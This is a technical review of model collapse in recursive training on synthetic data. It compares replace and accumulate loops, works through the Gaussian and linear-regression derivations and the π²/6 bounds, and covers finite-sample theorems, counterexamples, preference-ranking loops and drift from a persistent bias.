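# Conditions under which recursive training on model outputs avoids collapse

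## The retraining loop and the meanings of collapse

A generative model learns patterns from text, images or other data and produces new items of the same kind. Developers train the large ones mostly on material from the web. Until a few years ago people had made nearly all of that material, but models now produce a good deal of it, so anyone who collects web data also collects the output of earlier models. "Model collapse" is the usual name for the damage that can build up when this cycle repeats. The name dates from 2023, and researchers have argued ever since about whether the damage is inevitable. Much of the argument is about what happens to the old data when new data arrive, and how much damage counts as collapse.

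Real data, in this literature, come from people or from whatever process the model imitates. Synthetic data come out of a trained model.

### The loop and what happens to old data

A developer trains a model on some data, samples a batch of new items from it, adds the batch to the data, and trains the next model on the combined data. One pass through these steps is a round.

Recursive training can happen without anyone intending it. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* that LAION-5B, a public collection of web images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, already contains images from several older generators. The models in the chain can also belong to different developers. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies models that accidentally train on one another's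 output.

The word "adds" hides the decision that matters most. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, compare three versions of it. In a replace loop, the new synthetic batch takes the place of all earlier data. In an accumulate loop, everything stays and each model trains on the whole pile. In an accumulate-subsample loop everything stays too, but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. Suppose a developer starts with 100 real items and every model generates 100 synthetic ones. The training sets then look like this:

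| Round | Replace | Accumulate | Accumulate-subsample (100 items from the pool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 real | 100 real | 100 real |
| 2 | 100 synthetic | 100 real, 100 synthetic | about 50 real, 50 synthetic |
| 3 | 100 synthetic | 100 real, 200 synthetic | about 33 real, 67 synthetic |
| 4 | 100 synthetic | 100 real, 300 synthetic | about 25 real, 75 synthetic |

The share of real data falls toward zero in both accumulating loops. But every model in the plain accumulate loop still trains on all 100 real items, while the hundredth model under subsampling trains on about one. Kazdan and colleagues consider replacement a poor model of the web, since people don't delete existing web data after training a model. They also question plain accumulation, because it requires each developer to use more computing power than the last, without end, so they offer subsampling as a compromise.

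A developer can also add fresh real data in every round, or keep the original real data but only the latest synthetic batch. Results from one arrangement often don't apply to another, so the first thing to check in any paper on collapse is which loop it uses.

### What happened when researchers replaced the data

The best-known results concern the replace loop and appear in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which followed a 2023 preprint by the same six authors, *The Curse of Recursion*. They describe an early and a late stage of collapse. In early collapse, the model loses information about the rare cases in the tail of the distribution. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that looks little like the original and often has much less variety.

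Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on the continuations. They measured the damage by perplexity on real test text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model scored 115 before any training on wikitext2 and 34 after training on the real text. When later rounds kept no real text, they reported a loss of 20 to 28 points. When they mixed a random 10% of the original text into every round, the loss was minor, so the article that people usually cite for the danger also contains some evidence for a remedy.

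Later models produced more of the sequences that the first model rated as highly likely, but also some that the first model would almost never have written. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, though not accurately. The ninth-generation model answered the same prompt with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The researchers suspected that repetition might be the cause and penalised it, but perplexity then doubled compared with the original runs.

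Some features of the set-up limit what one can conclude from it. The model is tiny, and each round fine-tuned a model already trained on a large human corpus rather than training one from scratch. The experiment also generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so part of the drift toward probable text may come from beam search rather than from retraining.

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error, which can compound over successive rounds of training. First, a finite sample misses parts of the true distribution. Second, a model may be unable to represent that distribution, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. Third, the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. They treat the first as primary, and it is the easiest to study on its own.

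### The wandering mean and the shrinking variance

The standard way to study it is to fit a Gaussian, or bell curve, repeatedly. A Gaussian has two parameters, a mean that sets its centre and a variance σ² that sets its width. The first round draws n real data points from a Gaussian and estimates its mean and variance from them. Each later round discards the old points, draws n new ones from the last fitted curve, and estimates the mean and variance again. This is a replace loop whose only error is sampling error.

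The average of n numbers typically misses the true mean by about σ/√n. The second model is centred on the first model's estimate and adds an independent error of its own. Later models are never fitted to the real data, so nothing corrects these errors. The estimated mean therefore follows a random walk, and after k fits its expected squared distance from the true mean is kσ²/n. With 100 numbers per round, the hundredth model's expected squared error equals the variance of the original data.

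The usual estimator of the variance is unbiased, so the variance averaged over many runs of the loop does not change. But each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and the product of many factors that average 1 still tends to shrink. For example, 1.5 times 0.5 is 0.75. Over enough rounds, the variance in a single run goes to zero with probability 1. With 100 numbers per round, the typical run loses half its variance in about 70 rounds.

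*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) bounds how fast this happens. The probability that the standard deviation still exceeds some small value ε after k rounds is at most (σ₀/ε)·exp(−k/(4n−1)), where σ₀ is the starting standard deviation. For n = 100 samples per round, the formula guarantees with 95% probability that the curve has shrunk to a tenth of its width by about round 2,100. The real process is faster than the bound, and Suresh and colleagues do not determine the exact time. More importantly, the time grows in proportion to n, so a loop with a million samples per round takes ten thousand times as long as one with 100.

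Shumailov and colleagues proved that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Suresh and colleagues proved that in any single run the mean converges to a finite value, because its steps shrink along with the variance. Both results hold because the expected value is an average over all possible runs, including a very few in which the variance grew for a long time and the mean moved far from the original. Those rare runs keep the average growing. A single run will almost certainly end with a narrow spike in the wrong place, rather than an error that grows without limit.

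For two bell curves, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance used in that theorem is the sum of a part from the means and a part from the widths. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that only the part from the means diverges. The width part stays bounded because a curve can't lose more width than it started with. So the same loop produces both the unbounded error and the loss of the tail, but neither causes the other.

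The way developers sample can also speed up the narrowing. Many image generators have a setting that keeps outputs close to the most typical ones, which makes individual pictures look better. Alemohammad and colleagues show that in the Gaussian loop this biased sampling makes the variance vanish faster, so the mean stops wandering sooner. In their experiments with image models, biased sampling preserved picture quality but also reduced diversity faster than neutral sampling did.

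A model that records only how often each word occurs is a closer analogy for text than a bell curve. If a word is missing from one round's sample, the next model gives it probability zero, and it can never return. Suresh and colleagues showed that a word that occurred λ times in the original corpus survives k rounds of replacement with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). After ten rounds, this lower bound is about 63% for a word that occurred ten times but only about 10% for a word that occurred once, and words that occur once make up a large part of any vocabulary.

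Schaeffer and colleagues consider the end of the same process, when only one outcome remains. The expected number of rounds to reach that point grows with the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution (a measure of its variety). They estimate that, taken at face value and at the scale of the public web, this would allow trillions of models before anyone noticed the onset. This is a fair reply to predictions of total collapse, but a weaker one to worries about rare words, which disappear first.

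All of this holds when each generation's data replace the earlier data. If the data accumulate instead, both the walk of the mean and the loss of variance in the Gaussian loop stop at finite limits.

### Why researchers disagree about whether collapse happens

Researchers disagree about whether collapse is a threat, even though the mathematics is well understood. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight different definitions of collapse. Many of the papers gave no explicit definition, and some switched between several. The eight definitions fall into three groups: those about test error (a model's average loss on real data it was not trained on), those about the shape of the distribution, and those about the scaling law (the rate at which error falls as the amount of data grows).

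Whether collapse occurs can depend solely on how it is defined. Schaeffer and colleagues check each definition in a simple case, linear regression, where each round fits a linear relation to the previous model's noisy predictions.

| Group | What counts as collapse | Replace | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising test error | Error rises catastrophically | yes | no |
| | Error rises at all, compared with real data alone | yes | yes |
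| | Error grows without bound | yes | no |
| Deformed distribution | Variance shrinks toward zero | no | no |
| | Clusters in the data vanish or blur together | no | no |
| | The tail disappears | no | no |
| | The model produces items that real data would not contain | no | no |
| Changed scaling law | Extra data reduce error at a different rate than real data would | yes | yes |

The deformed-distribution rows are marked "no" even for replacement because each round of the regression adds noise of a fixed size, which keeps the variance from vanishing. In the Gaussian loop, the variance row would be marked "yes". Whether a result counts as collapse therefore depends on the definition, the data regime and the kind of model.

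A single work can contain several of the definitions. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the 2023 preprint defines collapse as the loss of the tail and the entanglement of clusters, and then proves a theorem about unbounded error. In its language experiment the test perplexity rises, falls again and levels off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model, which is neither. The preprint's authors still call this collapse, because later models write text that the first would never have written. (A loss of 20 points on a base of 34, the low end of what the *Nature* article reports, would be nearly 60%. The two accounts do not quite match, possibly because one reads the peak and the other the plateau.)

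The clearest dispute between teams is over one error curve. Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on photographs of faces. They kept all the real photographs in every round and added synthetic faces to a growing pool, so this was an accumulate loop. They measured error as the Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistical features of generated and real images. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error doubled by the fifth round and then stayed flat. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays inevitable degradation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, looked at the same plot and concluded that accumulating data "avoids model collapse and does not merely delay it". The second team counted a rise in error as collapse only if it was unbounded, while the first counted any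 rise.

This diagnosis is convincing, but it comes from a party to the dispute, since Schaeffer is an author of both the survey and the critique. It also omits a simpler problem, which is that the published plot runs to about the sixth or seventh round, so a plateau that starts at the fifth rests on very few points. The curve is too short to support either "inevitable" or "avoids". The team behind the original result has since adopted more precise terms. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) classes a loop whose error levels off above the first model's as mitigated degradation, and distinguishes it from a loop that never degrades. The paper credits accumulation with mitigation.

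*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) uses an even stricter definition, counting any change in a model's predictions after training on its own output as forgetting. Degradation then follows from the definition, and the paper acknowledges that its explanation is tautological. This definition doesn't help identify the conditions under which a loop stays healthy, because hardly any loop could leave the model's predictions unchanged.

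Three of the meanings matter most in the debate about those conditions. *Unbounded error* means that test error keeps growing with each round. Only a proof can rule this out, since any experiment stops after some number of rounds. *Any loss against real-only training* means that a model does worse than one trained on the real data alone. This can happen in every round even when the loop is stable, and the comparison matters most to a developer who is deciding whether to filter out synthetic text. *Loss of the tail* means that rare cases disappear. Researchers have to measure this separately, because rare cases contribute little to average test error. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the popular fears overblown, but they expect real tail data to be lost and say that nobody knows how much or how fast.

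### Preference data

The data discussed so far are examples for a model to imitate. Developers of chat assistants also need data about which responses people like. These are usually preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label that records which one is better. A developer uses many such pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its responses score highly. Some methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs.

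The link between scores and labels is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A and B have equal rewards, the model gives A a 50% chance of being preferred. That rises to about 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and about 95% if it is higher by 3. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. Training finds the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. The model also assumes a single scale of quality. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, each group for good reasons, the reward model gives A a slightly higher reward and doesn't separately record why the 40% preferred B.

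Hired annotators are expensive, and the web is full of choices that people have already made, such as votes on forum answers. If one answer to a question has 40 votes and another has 3, the two form a ready-made preference pair. Using these pairs may create a loop. Someone posts a chatbot's reply on the forum, other users vote on it, and a developer collects the pair and trains a reward model on it. That reward model shapes the next chatbot, whose replies appear on the same forum. Votes can also reflect model output if voters ask a chatbot which answer is right. One or both texts in a pair from the web can therefore be synthetic, and so can the label, and a developer might not be able to tell which from the page.

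## Proofs that keeping old data bounds the error

A replace loop discards the original real data, the only data that could correct its mistakes. An accumulate loop keeps them, but it isn't obvious that this is enough, because their share of the training set shrinks every round. With equal batches, they make up a tenth of the set in the tenth round and a thousandth in the thousandth. Researchers have nevertheless proved, for a growing range of models, that the error in such a loop stays below a fixed limit. The simplest of these proofs, by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, is for linear regression, and the later ones discussed here build on the same idea in harder settings.

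### The regression loop

In linear regression, a model predicts a number (the label) as a weighted sum of d input numbers. Each real label is the sum given by the true weights w*, plus random noise with variance σ². The first round fits the weights to n real examples by least squares, choosing the weights that minimize the total squared error. Each synthetic batch reuses the same n inputs, and its labels are the fitted model's predictions plus new noise of the same variance. The next round fits the weights either to this batch alone (replace) or to this batch and all earlier data (accumulate). Gerstgrasser and colleagues took this set-up from Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe, who had already solved the replace version.

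Let ŵₖ be the fitted weights after round k, and let eₖ be the error that the noise in batch k would cause in a fit to that batch alone. A fit to the first batch, which is real data, would give w* + e₁. The previous model labels each later batch k, so a fit to that batch alone would give ŵₖ₋₁ + eₖ. Because all the batches share the same inputs, a least-squares fit to all of them together is the average of the separate fits.

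In an accumulate loop, round k therefore averages k separate fits. The fits to the k − 1 older batches average to ŵₖ₋₁, since the previous round computed exactly that average. The fit to the newest batch is ŵₖ₋₁ + eₖ. Putting them together gives

ŵₖ = [(k − 1)·ŵₖ₋₁ + (ŵₖ₋₁ + eₖ)] / k = ŵₖ₋₁ + eₖ/k.

So the new estimate equals the old one plus the new noise divided by the round number. In a replace loop there is nothing to average with, and the new estimate is ŵₖ₋₁ + eₖ. Following both rules back to the first round gives:

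- Replace: ŵₖ = w* + e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + … + eₖ
- Accumulate: ŵₖ = w* + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₖ/k

Test error here means the expected squared error on new real examples, minus the σ² that no model can predict. If the inputs are independent of each other and have variance 1, this equals the expected squared distance between the fitted and the true weights. The noise terms are independent, so their expected squares add up. Each term has an expected square of σ²d/(n − d − 1), which is roughly σ²/n for each of the d weights. Dividing a term by k divides its square by k², and the test errors after k rounds are:

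- Replace: σ²d/(n − d − 1) × (1 + 1 + 1 + … + 1) = σ²d/(n − d − 1) × k
- Accumulate: σ²d/(n − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²), which never exceeds σ²d/(n − d − 1) × π²/6

Euler showed that the infinite sum of 1/k² equals π²/6, about 1.645. A simpler argument shows that the sum is finite. For k ≥ 2, 1/k² is smaller than 1/(k − 1) − 1/k. These differences add up to 1, because everything except the first term cancels. The k = 1 term adds another 1, so the whole sum is below 2.

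Suppose there are 100 weights, 1,101 examples per round and a noise variance of 1. The first model's error is then 100/1,000 = 0.1. After ten rounds the error is 1.0 in the replace loop and about 0.155 in the accumulate loop, where it never exceeds about 0.164.

The first noise term, e₁, never shrinks in the accumulate formula. Every later batch contains the first model's mistake, so adding synthetic data can't average it away. New real labels would. With ten real batches instead of one real and nine synthetic, the error would be 0.01. Accumulation therefore keeps later models from becoming much worse than the first but never improves on it.

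### Whether the larger training set explains it

A model in the tenth round of an accumulate loop trains on ten times as much data as its counterpart in a replace loop, which alone might explain why it does better. Gerstgrasser and colleagues check this with an intermediate case that Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had pointed out to them. In round k, this third loop discards all earlier data and draws k new batches from the latest model. Its training sets are as large as those in the accumulate loop, but entirely synthetic.

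Each of the k new batches adds an independent noise term, and averaging these terms reduces the expected squared error to 1/k of the original, rather than 1/k². The errors then add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, like the logarithm of k. In the example, the test error after ten rounds is about 0.29.

| Round | Replace | All synthetic, growing sets | Accumulate | All real, growing sets |
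|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.293 | 0.155 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.519 | 0.163 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.749 | 0.164 | 0.0001 |

The two middle columns differ because the all-synthetic loop adds more new noise in each round. Every batch in that loop adds new noise, whereas only one of the k batches in the accumulate loop is new. The noise in the older batches has already affected the estimate, and training on them again adds no more.

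Larger training sets do slow the growth of error, though. The all-synthetic loop would take more than 12,000 rounds to reach an error of 1.0, which the replace loop reaches in ten. If round k drew k² new batches instead of k, the errors would add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, and the ceiling would be the same as under accumulation. Enough synthetic data can therefore also bound the error in this model, but on this schedule the hundredth round uses 10,000 new batches, compared with one under accumulation.

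### The limit for a fitted bell curve

The regression loop generates only labels for fixed inputs. A generative model has to produce the whole item, and it can lose variety as well as accuracy. Kazdan and colleagues therefore prove a similar result for the repeatedly fitted Gaussian, whose mean drifts and whose variance shrinks to zero when new data replace the old. In their loop, the old data are kept, and each round adds n new points sampled from the latest Gaussian.

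The mean follows the same rule as the regression weights: the new estimate is the old one plus the sampling error of the latest batch divided by the round number. For the variance, they show that round k multiplies its expected value by 1 − 1/(nk²). With 100 points per round the factors are 0.99, 0.9975, 0.9989 and so on, and they approach 1 fast enough for the product to stay well above zero. With the same estimator, a replace loop would multiply the expected variance by 0.99 in every round, and the product would go to zero. Euler also found the value of the infinite product, and it gives the share of the original variance that survives on average after infinitely many rounds:

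sin(π/√n) / (π/√n).

For n = 10 this is about 84% of the original variance, and for n = 100 about 98%. The expected squared error of the mean approaches the remainder, which is about 16% for n = 10 and 1.6% for n = 100.

Part of the lost variance comes from the estimator rather than from recursion. The main text describes an unbiased estimator, but the proof divides the squared deviations by the number of points, which makes the estimate slightly too low even for real data. With n = 10, this lowers the variance by 10% in the first fit. The synthetic rounds remove only about 6 percentage points more.

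For large n, the formula for the mean's error is also very close to π²/6 times σ²/n, where σ²/n is the error of the first fit. Endless retraining therefore raises the squared error by about 64% over the first model's, for both the bell curve and the regression model.

Both theorems assume that every round adds the same amount of data, which is doubtful for the web, where the amount of generated text could grow quickly. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, remove this assumption for Gaussians of any dimension. They show that the average loss of variance equals the expected squared error of the mean, and that neither can exceed twice its first-round value, whatever the sizes of the later batches. A huge batch does little damage because the average of many points is accurate, and a tiny one because it has little weight in the accumulated data.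 The worst case is adding one point at a time, for which the cancelling argument given above for the regression sum yields the factor of 2.

Turgeman and Tirer also determine when the error goes to zero. This requires fresh real data, but the real points don't have to be identified. Each round's new real points make up some share of all the data accumulated by then, and the estimates converge to the truth exactly when the sum of these shares over all rounds is infinite. With equal batches, round k's batch is about 1/k of the accumulated data. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite, so even 1% is enough. If the real fraction of each batch falls like 1/k, the shares add up like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite, and some error never goes away. Convergence can be very slow. When more than half of each batch is synthetic, the mean approaches the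 truth more slowly than with real data alone, and the rate worsens as the synthetic share rises.

### Other model families

The derivations for linear regression and bell curves use exact formulas for the estimates. Logistic regression, which predicts probabilities, has no such formula, so those derivations can't be repeated line by line. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, show that the same factor still applies to a wide class of models when the sample is large.

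The proofs assume that the data come from an exponential family. This standard class includes the normal, binomial, Poisson and gamma distributions, and also covers logistic regression. If the model predicts a response from features, the features must come from a known distribution that doesn't change between rounds. The proofs also require that, in large samples, the error of the estimate is approximately an average of separate contributions from the individual data points. Most common estimators have this property, including the median and the usual fits of logistic regression.

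The proof compares the actual loop with an imaginary one in which every batch is real. With n real points, the first model's parameters differ from the true ones by an amount of order 1/√n. A shift that small is hard to detect in a batch of n points, so a synthetic batch looks almost like a real one. Statisticians call this relation contiguity, meaning that if an event's probability goes to zero in the imaginary loop as n grows, it also goes to zero in the actual loop. With a classical result by Lucien Le Cam, one can then work out how the estimates behave in the imaginary loop, where all the points are independent, and convert the answer to the actual loop. When Dey and Donoho do this for accumulated data, they again find that each estimate equals the previous one plus new noise divided by the round number.

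The variance of the estimate after k rounds is therefore k times that of the first model under replacement, and 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/k² times under accumulation. The expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted distributions (the excess in the usual training loss of language models) grows by the same factors. Dey and Donoho express the result as statistical efficiency. After any number of accumulating rounds, a model that started from 1,000 real items is about as accurate as one trained once on 608 real items. After ten replacing rounds, it is about as accurate as one trained on 100. Dey and Donoho credit Jordan Awan and Zhanrui Cai with observing in 2020, before anyone spoke of model collapse, that an estimate from data simulated by a fitted model has twice the variance of the original estimate, which matches the replacement formula for two rounds.

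In logistic regressions on four small public datasets, including the Titanic passenger list, the test loss hardly rose over 50 rounds when data accumulated, and rose much more when new data replaced old. Dey and Donoho argue that the theory is relevant to neural networks because the last layer of a language model is a form of logistic regression. But the theorem treats the features that enter this layer as given, while a language model learns its features from the same contaminated data. The theorem therefore applies to retraining only the last layer, and is at most an analogy for training the whole network.

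The result also doesn't cover the accumulate-subsample loop, in which each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. Dey and Donoho could not find a formula for this case, so they simulated a million runs of the limiting process for 100 rounds, with the median as the estimator. The variance seemed to level off above π²/6 times its starting value, but they could not tell whether it had converged or was still growing slowly.

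A more basic gap comes from the order of limits in the proof. Dey and Donoho first fix the number of rounds k, then let the sample size n grow without limit. The share of real data therefore stays at 1/k and never vanishes. The result also doesn't establish how large n must be for a given k. If the loop had an additional error of k/n, that error would vanish as n grew for any fixed k, and the theorem would still be true. But for a developer with a fixed n and an open-ended number of rounds, the error would grow without limit. Ruling this out requires a bound that holds for specific, finite values of both k and n.

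### A bound for finite samples

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove such a bound for maximum likelihood estimation, the method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Language models train on the same objective, though training only approximates the best parameters. They study an accumulate loop with n points in each batch. The assumptions are close to those that statisticians have used since the 1940s to show that maximum likelihood works on real data. In plain words:

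- The true distribution belongs to the model family, and its parameters don't lie at the edge of the allowed range.
- Different parameters give different distributions, and all the distributions in the family allow the same set of outcomes.
- The logarithm of a data point's probability changes smoothly as the parameters change. Near the true parameters its slope is rarely large, and its second and third derivatives have fixed upper limits.
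- Near the true parameters, every small change of the parameters noticeably changes the distribution, so that the data can determine all of them. (Formally, the Fisher information, which measures how much a data point reveals about the parameters, has a positive lower limit in every direction.)

Let d be the number of parameters and δ the acceptable probability of failure. Under these assumptions there are constants c and C such that, whenever

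n ≥ c · (log k + 1)² · log²(7dk/δ),

the parameters after k rounds lie within C·√(log(4d/δ)/n) of the true ones with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The number of rounds doesn't appear in this distance. It appears only in the condition on n, and only inside logarithms, which is why Barzilai and Shamir call the requirement polylogarithmic. With 100 parameters and a 5% probability of failure, going from ten rounds to a million raises the required sample size by a factor of about 78. By the millionth round, only one training point in a million is real.

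A few real points can keep the model in place because the synthetic points don't shift the estimate in any particular direction. On average, the current model's own parameters best fit a batch drawn from that model, so adding the batch to the data moves the estimate only by random noise. The real data placed the estimate near the truth in the first round, and each later batch repeats that estimate with a little noise. The bound therefore depends on how much noise builds up over the rounds, and not directly on the share of real data. The argument can fail if the fitting procedure is biased, because every round can then move the estimate in the same direction, and the errors no longer cancel.

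The proof first shows that the refit in round k moves the parameters by at most about 1/k times 1/√n. Adding up these lengths gives a bound proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. This bound is too loose because it ignores the fact that random moves partly cancel. To account for the cancellation, Barzilai and Shamir approximate each move itself. The current parameters are already the best fit to the old data, so the gradient of the loss on that data is zero there, and only the newest batch moves them. The size of the move depends on the curvature of the total loss, which is proportional to the number of batches. The move in round k is therefore approximately the noise from the newest batch divided by k, as in linear regression.

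This noise averages zero at each step, given all the earlier steps. The sum of the steps is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, and its variance is the sum of the steps' variances. Those variances shrink in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9, …, so their total is at most π²/6 times a constant divided by n.

There is a remainder because the curvature of a general model changes with the parameters and the sampled data. These changes can be correlated with the noise, so Barzilai and Shamir can't rely on cancellation to bound the remainder. They add up absolute sizes instead, which gives a bound of order log k · log(dk/δ)/n. This is smaller than the main error, of order 1/√n, once n exceeds the square of the product of the two logarithms, hence the theorem's condition on n. The bound for each round also relies on all the earlier estimates being close to the truth, so the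 proof uses induction on the rounds.

Turgeman and Tirer point out that for a fixed n this guarantee ends after a finite number of rounds. Solving the condition for k gives a limit of exp((n/c)^(1/4)) rounds. With a million points per round, that is tens of trillions of rounds if c is 1, but fewer than 300 if c is 1,000. The constant c depends on how smooth the model is and how well the data determine its parameters, and nobody has worked it out for a neural network. The loop may keep working after the guarantee ends, as it does in the Gaussian case, where the error stays bounded for any number of rounds.

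Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions, at least approximately, but there are reasons to doubt this. In many networks, one can double the weights going into a unit and halve those coming out without changing any output, so the Fisher information has no positive lower bound. All of these proofs also assume that the model can represent the true distribution, but probably no setting of a language model's weights reproduces human text exactly. The proofs cover sampling error but not the other two sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues described, the limits of the model and of the training procedure. Strictly speaking, even a bell curve with unknown variance fails one condition, because the slope of its log-probability is large too often. This suggests that the conditions are stricter than necessary, and Barzilai and Shamir say that they could be relaxed.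 They can't be dropped altogether, however, since the same paper constructs less smooth models that collapse even when the original data stay in the training set.

### Rankings from pairwise comparisons

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists the settings in which researchers have proved that mixing real with synthetic data limits collapse: linear models and their generalisations, Gaussians, kernel methods, maximum likelihood estimation and softmax classifiers. The Bradley–Terry model of preferences is a logistic regression on differences between scores, so Dey and Donoho's result should already apply to it when the set of items is fixed and the number of comparisons is very large. Real rankings often don't fit these conditions, because there may be thousands of items, each with its own unknown score, and people may have compared only a small fraction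 of the possible pairs.

Jin and Yu (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Entity Ranking under Iterative Synthetic Data Augmentation*, prove a bound for this situation. Their loop starts with real comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of items and fits a score to each item. Each later round draws new random pairs, picks the winners at random with probabilities given by the fitted scores and the Bradley–Terry formula, adds these synthetic comparisons to all earlier ones, and refits the scores. They show that the scores remain accurate even though the share of real comparisons goes to zero. The number of rounds can grow as any fixed power of the number of items, such as its square or cube, provided that the comparisons aren't too sparse.

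Jin and Yu bound the error of the worst single score as well as the overall error. This matters for a ranking because the average error can be small even when one item is far from its proper place. The proof again uses induction over the rounds. To bound the error of single scores, it also compares each fit with one that leaves out the data on one item. Jin and Yu support the result with simulations and the Arena Human Preference 140k dataset, in which people chose between the answers of different chatbots.

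Only the labels in this loop are synthetic. The items are the same in every round, the real comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the synthetic ones come from a fitted version of that model. The theorem therefore applies when a developer uses a reward model to label more pairs from a fixed collection of responses. It doesn't cover cases where chatbots keep adding new responses to the collection, or where the labels come from a model whose preferences differ systematically from people's.

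## Proofs of what else is needed besides keeping old data

The proofs for accumulated data assume that a small error in a model's parameters changes its output only slightly. If the model is too sensitive to its parameters, recursive training can collapse in the second round. The proofs also assume that the errors in synthetic batches average to zero. Unless fresh real data keep arriving, a model whose synthetic batches all err in the same direction drifts without limit, even if the original real data stay in the training set.

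### Model families that fail at the second fit

Barzilai and Shamir constructed a family of distributions that maximum likelihood learns well from real data, but that can fail as soon as the model's own samples join the training set. The real data in their example are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model has a parameter α, which lies between 0 and 1/4, and its output is a mixture of four parts:

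- with probability 1/2, a number anywhere between 0 and 1
- with probability (1 − α)/2, a number between 0 and 1 − 2α
- with probability α/4, a number between 2 and 3
- with probability α/4, a number inside a narrow spike somewhere between 2 and 3

A second parameter sets the position of the spike, which narrows extremely fast as α grows. At α = 0 the last two parts disappear, and the model matches the real data exactly.

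The first fit comes very close to this. A larger α shortens the second part's interval and makes the numbers inside it more probable, so the fit raises α until the interval ends at the largest data point. With n data points, the largest is typically about 1/n below 1, so α is about 1/(2n). Barzilai and Shamir measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With a probability of at least 1 − 1/n, the error after the first fit is at most log(n)/n, or about 0.7% for 1,000 points.

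But α is no longer exactly zero, so the model produces a number between 2 and 3 about once in every 4n samples. A batch of n synthetic points has roughly a 20% chance of containing one. If it does, the second fit can place the spike on that number and raise α to narrow the spike, which makes the number far more probable. The probability of the other points falls little by comparison, because the first part of the mixture gives them a reasonable probability whatever α is. With a narrow enough spike, the gain in likelihood from that one number outweighs the loss from all the real data. For 100 points per round, a width of about 10⁻²² at α = 1/4 would be enough. The model would then put an eighth of its output in a region where real data never occur.

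The required width depends on n, so this construction needs a different family for each sample size. Barzilai and Shamir remove that restriction with a longer chain of intervals. Once the model reaches an interval, it has a small chance of producing a number in the next one, and a number far enough along the chain triggers the spike. A single family then collapses for every n, though it may need more rounds when n is larger. The number of rounds can grow arbitrarily slowly, for example in proportion to log log n, which rises only from 2.6 to 3.3 as n goes from a million to a trillion.

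Barzilai and Shamir attribute the collapse to a lack of smoothness, since a slight change in the parameters can change the model enormously. They think a counterexample without this behaviour is unlikely to exist, but they haven't proved it. Their example doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness, because it also breaks other conditions of their theorem. The true α lies at the edge of the allowed range, and the model can produce numbers above 2 only when α is positive. Language models give every token a probability above zero, so the set of outputs they can produce doesn't change with their parameters. No text can have a probability above 1, which also limits how much one stray item can improve a fit. The counterexamples disprove the general claim that accumulation prevents collapse whenever a model can learn from real data, but they are weak evidence about the models developers use.

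### The same bias in every round

The π²/6 bound covers random noise, which partly cancels because it pushes the estimate in a different direction each round. It does not cover a more common problem, a bias that pushes the estimate in the same direction with every synthetic batch. Such a bias can arise when a developer samples in a way that favours typical outputs, a filter removes long texts, or people keep the outputs they like best.

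In the regression loop, each round of accumulation moves the weights by the newest batch's noise divided by the round number. A bias b in that batch is divided in the same way, so

ŵₖ = ŵₖ₋₁ + (b + eₖ)/k.

The first batch is real and has no bias. The noise terms still average zero, so the expected distance from the true weights after k rounds is

b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k).

This drift is about 1.9b after ten rounds and 4.2b after 100. It grows without limit, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, and so is the sum of the next four terms, the sum of the eight after them, and so on. But it grows slowly. Each tenfold increase in rounds adds about 2.3b, so the drift takes more than 33,000 rounds to reach 10b. A replace loop would drift by b every round and reach 9b after ten.

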